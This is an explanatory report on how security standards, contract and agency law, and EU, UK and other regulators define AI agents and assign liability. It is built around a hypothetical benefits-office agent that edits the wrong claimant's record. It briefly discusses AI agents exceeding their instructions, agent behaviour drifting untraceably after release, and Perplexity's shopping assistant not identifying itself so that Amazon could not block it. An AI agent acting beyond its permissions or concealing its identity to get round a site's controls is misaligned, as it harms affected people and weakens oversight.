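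*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) surveys the current proposals. The IETF's working group on workload identity has taken up a draft called the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). Two unrelated proposals are called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for signing in to one service with an account from another. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth, the standard that lets people give one program access to their account at another without sharing their password.

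Flanagan compares the proposals by the functions that an agent system needs. One is identity, which includes establishing whether an interaction involves a piece of software, one running instance of it, its operator or its principal. If the benefits office runs three copies of its AI agent, "case-agent-1" could name the program or only one of the copies. An investigator trying to find the copy that had the wrong record open would need a name specific to that copy. Flanagan treats the agent's mission as a separate function, covering what it is trying to accomplish, on whose behalf and within what constraints, whereas the six agencies include goals in their definition of an agent.

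An OpenID Foundation group (2026) raised a more practical concern in a response to NIST. It warned that people and AI agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. For example, the benefits office may decide to give its AI agent access to a single case for ten minutes, then find that its database can only grant access to all cases.

### The definitions compared

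The table shows what each source requires before something counts as an agent, and what an organisation should then do.

| Source | AI model | Tools | Autonomy | Goals | Delegated authority | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues, concept paper | Unclear, as "software agents" are included | Other resources, to supply context | Limited human supervision | Complex goals | Not in the definition; the project would link agents to users | None; a practice guide is planned |
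| NIST, request for information | Yes, generative | Yes | Discretionary actions with lasting outside effects | Not required | Not required | None; responses inform later guidelines |
| NIST, overlays for agents | Yes | Not specified | Yes, for single agents | Complex workflows, for multi-agent systems | Not specified | Adapted SP 800-53 controls, once NIST issues them |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including underspecified ones | Permission to act, though not from a named person | Own identity and keys, a register entry, least privilege (all advisory) |
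| ISO/IEC 22989 | No | No | No | Yes | No | None |
| OWASP, 2025 list for LLM applications | Yes, an LLM | A matter of degree | A matter of degree | Not required | Permissions, as a matter of degree | Remove unneeded functions, permissions and autonomy |
| IETF draft | Yes, an LLM | Yes | Optional | A stopping condition | Optional | Authenticate as a workload |

Delegated authority has the least support of any column in the table. None of these sources requires that an identifiable person or organisation have granted a system its power to act for it to count as an agent. Several recommend a link to such a person or organisation, but as something to add once an organisation has an agent.

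### The office's four components

The AI agent meets every definition in the table because it uses a model in a loop, looks things up, and changes records without asking anyone. Only CAISI's request might exclude it, and only if the office restricts it to making proposals.

If the spam filter is a conventional one with no LLM, it is an agent under ISO/IEC 22989 and the loose wording of NIST's announcement. It may also be an agent under the concept paper's definition, depending on whether keeping out junk counts as a complex goal. It is not an agent under the other definitions.

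Whether the orchestrator is an agent depends on how the office built it. If it follows fixed routing rules, it has no model, so it falls outside the six agencies' definition and the IETF draft's. But when the agencies recommend a separation of duties, they list "Orchestrator" as an example role, alongside "Reader" and "Actuator", and they do not exclude rule-based orchestrators. If the supplier replaces the routing rules with an LLM in a routine update, the orchestrator becomes an agent under most of the definitions, even though its permissions have not changed. The office would have to notice the change to issue new keys.

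The classifier is the reverse case, since it has a model but hardly any power to act. Without tools, it is not an agent for CAISI, and NCCoE's project also excludes it if it works only from its training data. Two recommendations in the six agencies' guidance fit the classifier about equally well. One is a "secondary agent" that checks new tasks against policy before execution, much as the classifier does with proposed changes. The other is layers of guardrails, including specialised machine-learning algorithms that detect and filter prohibited behaviour. The classifier should have its own keys and an entry in the register if the office calls it a secondary agent, but it would need neither if the office calls it a guardrail.

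That choice also affects the log. The agencies recommend recording all interactions between agents and all tool use by agents. In the case of the wrong record, the orchestrator sent the proposal to the classifier, which returned "allow". If the orchestrator is an agent, the classifier's answer is at least the result of a tool call and belongs in the log in readable form. If neither component is an agent, neither recommendation covers the exchange, and the office would have to rely on the agencies' more general advice to keep comprehensive logs. The claimant's payment went down because of that exchange, so an investigator would need to see it whatever the office called the two components.

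## Does the law see software as an agent or as its user's tool?

Whichever security definition the benefits office adopts, a claimant who loses money will want to know who is liable. Legislators began to address this question in the 1990s, when companies were letting computers place and accept orders. They decided that software could make a contract that binds the person or company using it. Courts have mostly reasoned the same way since, though one of the main statutes confusingly calls the software an "agent".

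### Electronic agents

That statute is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model text for US state legislatures. According to the law firm Proskauer's overview *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The drafters mainly wanted to give electronic records and signatures the same legal standing as paper ones, but they also had to deal with contracts that nobody had read before they took effect.

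UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or similar automated means that independently starts an action or responds to electronic records, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". The software behind an ordinary web shop meets this definition. In one example from the official comments, a customer orders books from Bookseller.com, which acts through an electronic agent when its computer takes and confirms the order. In another, a carmaker's computer orders parts under preset rules, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment. Both companies act through electronic agents, and no person reviews the sale.

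This definition doesn't require an AI model or a goal, so it covers far more software than most 2026 security definitions. UETA also applies to dealings with government if both sides have agreed to deal electronically. The office's spam filter could well be an electronic agent, because it responds to e-mails without anyone's review.

An electronic agent under UETA is a tool by the definition given earlier, and calling it an agent does not make the software responsible for anything. The drafters explain that it is a machine with "a tool function", and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". They add in their introduction that the actions of electronic agents bind the user whether or not a person reviewed the transaction.

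The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, but they thought it conceivable that programs would be able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically" during the statute's useful life. They had in mind computers that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to cover these abilities. The drafters did not suggest that such a program would become a legal person, or that its user would no longer be bound.

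The office's AI agent only partly fits their prediction. It probably does not rewrite its own program while it handles a case, but "preset programming" does not describe it well either, because nobody wrote a rule for choosing between two people with the same name.

### Automated systems

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, using the term "automated system" instead of "agent". The law defines this as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person" (UNCITRAL, 2025). The system may or may not be deterministic (always giving the same output for the same input), so the term covers both fixed scripts and AI agents. Because of the word "necessary", a system still counts as automated even if someone oversees it.

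In the guide, UNCITRAL describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". It recognised that AI systems can pursue a predefined objective instead of performing predefined actions, and that people sometimes call such systems autonomous. But it left "autonomous" out of the model law because the word might suggest that the systems have a will of their own. It avoided "decision" for the same reason.

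The model law attributes an automated system's action to a person as follows:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to defeat the attribution.

It can be hard to tell who "uses" a system when one company builds it, another hosts it and a third does business through it. UNCITRAL's guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action, among other factors. An action can be attributed to the user even if they did not know about that particular action. Attribution only identifies the person behind the action, and other laws determine whether that person is liable.

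The model law has no force until a country enacts it, and it covers only contracts. A benefit payment usually depends on legislation rather than a contract, so the model law would not decide the case of the wrong record. The office could still follow its approach by recording in advance who is using each component and for what.

### Why a program cannot be an agent at common law

The common law of agency, which judges developed case by case, is much older than either text. Agency requires that both sides consent and that the principal control the agent, and it allows the agent to change the principal's legal position. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of an estate agent who rents out a landlord's property. In return, the agent owes the principal duties, including loyalty, reasonable care and obedience to lawful instructions.

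The Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, is an influential summary of US agency law. Under the Restatement, both principal and agent must be persons, a category that includes companies and other organisations that can hold rights and owe obligations. According to its commentary, a computer program can be neither, and is treated as an instrument of the people who use it. If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, the legal consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument.

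The office's AI agent would pass one part of the common-law test, because the office can control it by limiting its permissions or switching it off. It would fail the others. It never agreed to work for the office and could not have refused. It also cannot owe duties in any useful sense, because it has nothing to lose by breaking them. (Companies that supply software are persons, so they can be agents. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed a claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.)

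Agency law protects principals as well as the people they deal with, which is also a practical reason to keep software out of it. A principal is generally bound only by what an agent had, or appeared to have, authority to do. Someone misled by an agent with no authority may have to sue the agent instead. If the AI agent were a legal agent, the office might argue that the AI agent had no authority to touch a stranger's record, which would leave the claimant with a claim against a program that has no assets.

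### The case for revising the rule

The case for change starts with how little users may know about what their AI agents will do. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish between goal autonomy, which only the human user has, and solution autonomy, which the user gives to the AI. The benefits office sets the goal of keeping case records up to date, and its AI agent works out how to do so for each e-mail. With a conventional tool, the user or the manufacturer normally chooses the method.

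Reed and colleagues consider treating an AI agent like a human agent or like a machine, and find that neither approach makes it easy to hold users responsible if they cannot predict how the AI agent will pursue a goal. People's legal responsibility for their human agents, or for machines that fail, depends on which risks they could foresee and which precautions they took, so it is not absolute.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) has a good reply to part of this argument. Negligence requires that a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. There have been enough published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions that an organisation ought to know the risk. By that reasoning, it would be enough that any competent office could foresee mismatched names, even if this office could not have predicted that its AI agent would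 confuse these two claimants.

Krook goes further than most and argues that "agent" is the right word because users delegate authority to the software. A prompt, like a principal's instructions, sets the goals and limits of the task. But the developer's instructions also constrain the AI agent, and traditional agency has no such third party. Krook would still impose liability on people and companies, and finds holding AI agents themselves responsible unsatisfying on practical grounds.

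Legislators or judges could borrow parts of agency law without pretending that software had consented to anything. They could, for example, use the rule on apparent authority, which depends on what the principal has led other people to believe, so the agent's consent matters less. An optional article in UNCITRAL's model law has a similar effect to a limit on authority, without requiring anyone to call the software an agent. Suppose a shop's pricing program offers a €2,000 laptop for €2. The buyer could not rely on the offer if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it.

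Blycha and colleagues propose another option, which is to register AI systems as "legal objects", each tied to at least one identified person or organisation. They point out that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their prediction of widespread economic instability without such measures seems speculative, and they are promoting their own architecture. But the gap they describe exists at the benefits office, where the AI agent's certificate proves that the program calling the database is case-agent-1 but doesn't identify who must repay a claimant.

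### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, is the best-known dispute about a company denying responsibility for its software. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot indicated that travellers could claim its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out the discount after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

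Air Canada denied liability for what its representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, an argument it found remarkable. Blycha and colleagues describe the airline as having argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but that was the tribunal's interpretation. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

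Air Canada would probably have been in the same position if a human employee had given the same answer, because a company is often liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning did not depend on whether the chatbot's answer came from an LLM or a list of scripted replies.

### Amazon and the shopping assistant

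In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the question of who had used the software had two plausible answers. Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store.

*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), an opinion from the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, describes how the Assistant works. When a customer asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store. The browser on the customer's computer then requests pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

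Much of the dispute concerned the "user-agent string", a short text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed its AI agent and allowed Amazon to block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant. Without a string that identifies the agent, a request from the Assistant looks much like one from the customer. The situation resembles an AI agent using a caseworker's login, except that the customer has agreed to the arrangement and Amazon has not.

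Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at the checkout without Apple itself visiting the shop. It argued that any intent was the user's, not the Assistant's.

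Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant moves around the store autonomously under directions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the same appeals court held a company called Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The two sides disagreed about who was responsible for the Assistant's actions, but neither argued that the Assistant itself was.

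The district court sided with Amazon, though it had indicated that the decision was close. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge issued a preliminary injunction on 9 March because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) called that decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents. The appeals court put the injunction on hold and then vacated it on 4 August.

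Judge Smith began with the word "whoever" in the statute, which refers to a person. However advanced the Assistant might be, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court then had to decide whether the customer or Perplexity was using the tool. It chose the customer, because Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The court also noted that the statute is mainly criminal, so judges should resolve genuine doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's interpretation, ordinary customers might have faced criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

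The ruling is narrow. The court did not decide whether the Assistant has to identify itself, whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort claims, or whether the result would change if Perplexity had more control over the Assistant. The court relied partly on where the software ran, which has little to do with autonomy. An equally autonomous assistant could run on its developer's servers and contact the shop from there, and a court might then find that the developer had accessed the shop's computers.

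Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The case has not reached a final judgment.

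The day before, Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's site saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them.

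Contract law may suit Amazon better. The appeals court noted that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Amazon could require customers to use only assistants that identify themselves, and enforce that requirement without showing that the assistant is more than a tool.

### Identification without liability

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under a broader rule in UNCITRAL's model law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from the consequences of breaking the law.

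Under AB 316, the injured person must still prove the rest of the case, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Leaving aside the special rules for suing public bodies, if someone sued the benefits office under California law, the office could not argue that case-agent-1 chose the wrong record by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error. Those two arguments can sound very similar when an AI agent does something surprising, and courts will have to decide how much of the forbidden defence defendants can reuse as an argument about foreseeability.

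A law can require disclosure that software is in use without treating the software as an agent, by placing the duty on people or organisations. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to influence a sale or a vote. The duty to disclose falls on the person using the bot. UNCITRAL's model law attributes an automated system's actions to its user, and leaves room for laws that require people to disclose that they are using such a system or how it works. The EU AI Act also places its disclosure duties on companies and other organisations.

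Giving case-agent-1 its own name and keys would therefore not by itself shift any liability to the program or away from the benefits office. The office could also ask applicants' AI assistants to identify themselves without treating the assistants as applicants. If an assistant reported the wrong income, the office would know that software had written the e-mail but could still treat the claim as the applicant's own.

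## How do AI laws and regulators cover agents without defining them?

Contract and agency law mostly matter after something has gone wrong, when a court has to decide who was using the software. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, creates duties that apply before any harm occurs, so companies and public bodies need to know in advance whether it covers their software. The Act defines "AI system" broadly but does not define "agent", and most of its duties depend on what people use the system for. British regulators have reached a similar position by applying existing laws.

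### The definition of an AI system

The definition, in Article 3(1), is one long sentence. It has seven elements, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025):

1. The system is machine-based, meaning that it runs on hardware and software.
2. Its developers designed it to operate with "varying levels of autonomy".
3. It may adapt after deployment, for example by learning from use. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes can still qualify.
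4. It has objectives, which its developers may have written into it or which an observer may have to deduce from its behaviour.
5. It "infers" from its input how to generate outputs.
6. The outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Almost any useful program runs on a machine and affects something, so most of the sorting has to come from autonomy and inference.

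The Act's preamble explains "varying levels of autonomy" as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission thinks this excludes only systems that people operate manually throughout. A program that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it works out the result by itself. The benefits office's classifier has enough autonomy, although it does nothing until the orchestrator sends it a proposal. The AI agent would have enough even if a caseworker had to approve every change, but it would not be autonomous under ISO's stricter definition. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places software that could change its own goals in "the domain of science fiction".

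The requirement that a system infer excludes many more programs. The Commission calls inference an indispensable condition and ties it largely to how the system was built. A system can infer if its developers used machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from data, or if experts encoded facts and rules from which the program draws its own conclusions. A program that only executes rules written by people does not infer. The Commission's examples of AI systems include a spam detector that learns from e-mails people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". The office's filter is therefore an AI system if its developers trained it this way, but not if it only blocks a list of senders.

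The Commission also separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose. Objectives are internal, such as maximising a score, while the purpose is the use the provider intends. A trained spam filter's objective might be to make as few labelling errors as possible, and its purpose might be to keep junk out of an office inbox. For the AI Act, this more or less settles whether a spam filter can have goals of its own, which ISO's definition of an agent leaves open.

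Under Article 3(1), a trained filter, the classifier and the AI agent are thus all AI systems, although most of the security definitions from 2026 would separate the AI agent from the filter. The orchestrator probably isn't an AI system if it follows fixed routing rules, but it could be part of a larger one that includes the other components.

### Where the definition stops

The preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission gives examples of several kinds of software that fall outside:

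- Basic data processing, such as a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month, or a dashboard that displays sales figures.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a preset formula.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.
- Software that speeds up established mathematical methods, such as a model that approximates cloud physics inside a weather simulation.

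The limit is hard to apply because some of the excluded software uses machine learning. The Commission accepts that the models in the last group can infer, but excludes them because they do not "transcend 'basic data processing'". It suggests that many years of use are one sign of this. But a system's age reveals little about how it works. Spam filters that learn from labelled e-mail have also been around for decades, and the Commission itself gives them as an example of an AI system.

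The Commission lists logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, among the traditional methods it excludes from the definition of AI. But developers can use logistic regression to build a spam filter, and the wording doesn't make clear whether that filter would count as AI because it detects spam or be excluded because it uses regression. Lenders use the same method to score borrowers, which the Act classifies as a high-risk use when it involves assessing creditworthiness. A lender with an old scoring model might argue that the model is not AI because the Commission excludes regression.

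The Commission is no clearer about hand-coded knowledge. It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI systems and lists search methods among the techniques that allow inference. But it excludes the chess program, even though it uses search, and elsewhere refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It also says that nobody can list every system that is in or out. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

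This uncertainty matters little for most software, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no duties under the Act, but it does matter for software with serious effects on people. For example, an overnight script that recalculates benefit payments is outside the definition if people wrote all of its rules, even though a mistake in it could underpay thousands of claimants.

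### The Commission's answer on agents

*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, from the European Commission's online help service, the AI Act Service Desk, explains that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different kinds of software. The Commission sees broad agreement only that an agent must be able to take input from its environment and act on that input. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, such as an LLM, and is itself an AI system. The Commission thinks the Act's existing definitions of "general-purpose AI model" and "AI system" are enough to cover agents, and that the rules for both apply. It describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

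Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition of an AI system may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, replied for the Commission with "preliminary observations". The Commission planned to monitor developments and left open whether it would do more.

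Lagodinsky's doubt seems weak on the wording alone. When the office's AI agent writes a new income figure to the case database, it has made a decision that influences a virtual environment. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that an AI agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1). The doubt is stronger for the Act's duties. The same paper cites earlier legal scholarship arguing that the Act assumes separate products with stable risks and fixed roles, and that this assumption is harder to sustain when systems adapt, delegate work and act through many tools.

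The duties apply from different dates:

- 2 February 2025: the bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The European Commission notes that developers of agents may need to build in safeguards to comply.
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards a decision to designate it as a "systemic risk", which brings further duties.
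- 2 August 2026: transparency duties for systems that interact with people or generate content.
- 2 December 2027: duties for high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment.
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The EU postponed the high-risk dates when it amended the Act in 2026. Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, a post on a German law blog, explains how the remaining duties fall on different organisations. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes. If the benefits office buys a finished AI agent, it is usually only a deployer. If it builds one on another company's LLM, it is both provider and deployer, while the LLM's developer has separate duties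 for the model.

A new telephone assistant from the AI company xAI shows why these roles matter. Since November 2026, it has been able to make calls for users in the United States, and its terms make the user the "caller of record", with sole responsibility. Under the EU Act, someone using such an assistant for private calls would not be a deployer, so the duties would stay with the provider.

An organisation can also become a provider without meaning to. If it uses a general-purpose agent to evaluate job applicants, it may have changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. If so, it has all the duties of a high-risk provider, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider for that use.

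The transparency rules may also require some agents to reveal whom they act for. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on these rules in July 2026. According to early readings reported by Digitalisierung & Recht, an agent acting autonomously for a person or organisation should disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents, and calling itself an "assistant" would not be enough. For example, an AI assistant that telephoned a benefits office for an applicant would have to give the applicant's name. EU regulators thus come close to asking for the link between an agent and its principal that NIST recommends for security reasons.

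### Duties that depend on what the agent does

Nannini and colleagues think the EU's legislators deliberately left agents undefined so that they wouldn't have to update the Act whenever AI designs changed. Most agents have a similar design anyway, with an LLM that calls other software. A provider's duties, they argue, depend on the domain in which the agent works, the external actions it performs and the people whose rights those actions affect.

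They test this on nine categories of agent. One is a customer-service agent that answers questions, looks up orders, issues refunds and passes difficult cases to staff. Its provider mainly has to follow the Act's transparency rules and data protection law, plus the EU's rules for online platforms if the agent runs on one. But the same agent can become a high-risk system if a company uses it in decisions about credit or insurance.

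A recruitment agent screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection letters. Recruitment is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, so the agent's provider must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight. This is true even though the agent does much the same technical work as other agents, such as reading text, consulting a database and sending messages. Data protection law on automated decisions may also apply, and the provider must pay close attention to bias.

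The same analysis would apply to the benefits office's AI agent. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. The Act exempts some systems that carry out only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Correcting an address looks procedural, but changing the income figure that determines the next payment is much closer to reducing a benefit, even if a separate script calculates the amount. Permission to edit that figure in the case database could therefore bring many more duties under the Act.

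Nannini and colleagues' strictest conclusion is that high-risk agentic systems whose behaviour drifts untraceably after release "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets those requirements before they release it, and they may have to do so again after a "substantial modification". Unlike a conventional program, an AI agent can start to behave differently without anyone editing it, because of what it has stored in memory or how earlier actions turned out. Suppose that the office's agent keeps notes on past cases and gradually stops checking income figures from certain employers. This could be adaptation that the provider anticipated or a substantial modification, and a provider that cannot trace the change cannot tell which.

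No court or regulator has confirmed that conclusion, and the technical standards that will specify the requirements were still drafts when they wrote. Much will depend on how much tracing the final standards require. Recording everything the agent read and did is feasible, but nobody can yet fully explain why an LLM produced a particular output.

### Britain, France and Singapore

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The future of agentic AI*, a March 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy, comes closest to a shared definition. According to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* (2026), the regulators describe agentic AI as acting on behalf of users. Unlike ordinary generative AI, which responds to queries,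 agentic systems can assess goals, plan workflows and carry out actions that affect the outside world.

On 30 October 2026 the four regulators issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The regulators hold businesses responsible. In a separate publication, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they answer for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. For the business, this has the same effect as the courts' view that software is a tool. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

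The data protection regulator, the ICO, has been just as firm, with one of its directors saying that the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The ICO has also asked for evidence on agentic AI to help it write guidance and a statutory code, so it evidently does not think the existing rules answer every question.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they build an AI system or buy it. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent arranges loans or makes payments. An app can also come under regulation after its launch. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026)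 gives the example of an app that at first only presents financial information and later adds regulated functions.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents to deal with them. A bank should work out how to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. A customer might approve every transaction or let the agent act within preset limits. The FCA can raise these practical questions of identity and delegated authority without deciding exactly what an agent is.

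The British government has said less about agents that deal with public services. As far as Loosemore (2026) knows, no senior figure has published a position on agents that use these services for citizens (*Latest Agentic Score*). Without one, a benefits office that received an application from someone's AI assistant would have to devise its own policy. Loosemore argues that the rules should not simply follow those for online shopping, because public services are universal and mistakes can have profound consequences.

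The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes agents in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) as able to reason, plan and coordinate several tasks with a degree of autonomy. The opinion also quotes a European Commission description of agents as operating autonomously in the sense that they are "not directly controlled by a human". The opinion's examples of what agents do include writing e-mails and creating images, which many security agencies would call ordinary generative AI.

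The broad description makes sense for a competition authority, which wants to know whether a few companies control the market. It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market in May 2026. If it had excluded assistants that only write text, it might have missed how companies turn a popular chatbot into a platform through which people reach other businesses. But the authority did not write the description to decide who is responsible for a wrong payment, and it would be a poor basis for doing so.

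Under Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, each agent has a responsible user or department. An organisation that follows the framework has to decide what counts as one agent before it can name who is responsible, so it cannot avoid defining agents as easily as a British firm can.

### Responsible organisations and unnamed components

Regulators benefit from not relying on labels. A company cannot avoid the AI Act by calling its agent an assistant, or avoid the need for FCA authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. The rules can also stay the same when the technology changes. If the benefits office's supplier replaced a rule-based component with an LLM, the office would still be responsible for the payments.

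Responsibility may be less complete further up the supply chain. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. British regulators can tell the office that it is responsible for its AI agent, but that does not settle how much of the cost the office could recover if a fault in the underlying LLM caused the error.

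The approach also gives the office no rule for deciding which of its components needs an identity. The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers of a "system", but Article 3(1) does not settle whether the office's four components form one system or several. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically. If the office treated all four components as one system, it might try to meet that requirement by logging every event under a single name. If the wrong record were then changed, the log could show that "the case system" had raised a claimant's income at 10:42, but not whether the orchestrator had assigned the wrong case or the AI agent had picked the wrong person.

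Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. The office's inventory would include changes to income, which staff could trace back to the AI agent that writes them and the classifier that allows them. This would identify the components that matter most to claimants, but not which components should have their own keys.

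The Act's cybersecurity requirements could still make separate identities legally necessary. Nannini and colleagues argue that providers must enforce limits on an agent's privileges outside the LLM, because an instruction in a prompt is not a reliable barrier. In the benefits office, the case database itself would have to reject a forbidden change. If the AI agent may change income and the orchestrator may only open cases, the database can enforce that difference only if it can distinguish between them.

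## Do autonomy and goal-directedness separate agents from tools?

Neither autonomy nor goal-directedness gives the benefits office a clear line between its agents and its tools. Many of the security definitions mention these properties, and researchers have tried to make both precise enough to measure. A component's autonomy depends largely on how an organisation has set it up, so the same program can become more or less autonomous overnight. Tests for goal-directedness have a firmer theoretical basis, but their results depend on where the tester draws the component's boundary, and researchers have tried them mostly in small simulated worlds.

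### Acting alone, choosing the means and choosing the goal

A program can be autonomous because it acts without anyone present, chooses how to reach a goal, or chooses the goal itself. The overnight script acts alone, but its programmers chose every step. The AI agent also acts alone, but it decides which records to open and which earlier claims to compare. If a caseworker had to approve each change, the AI agent would no longer act alone but would still choose its method. None of the office's software chooses its own goal.

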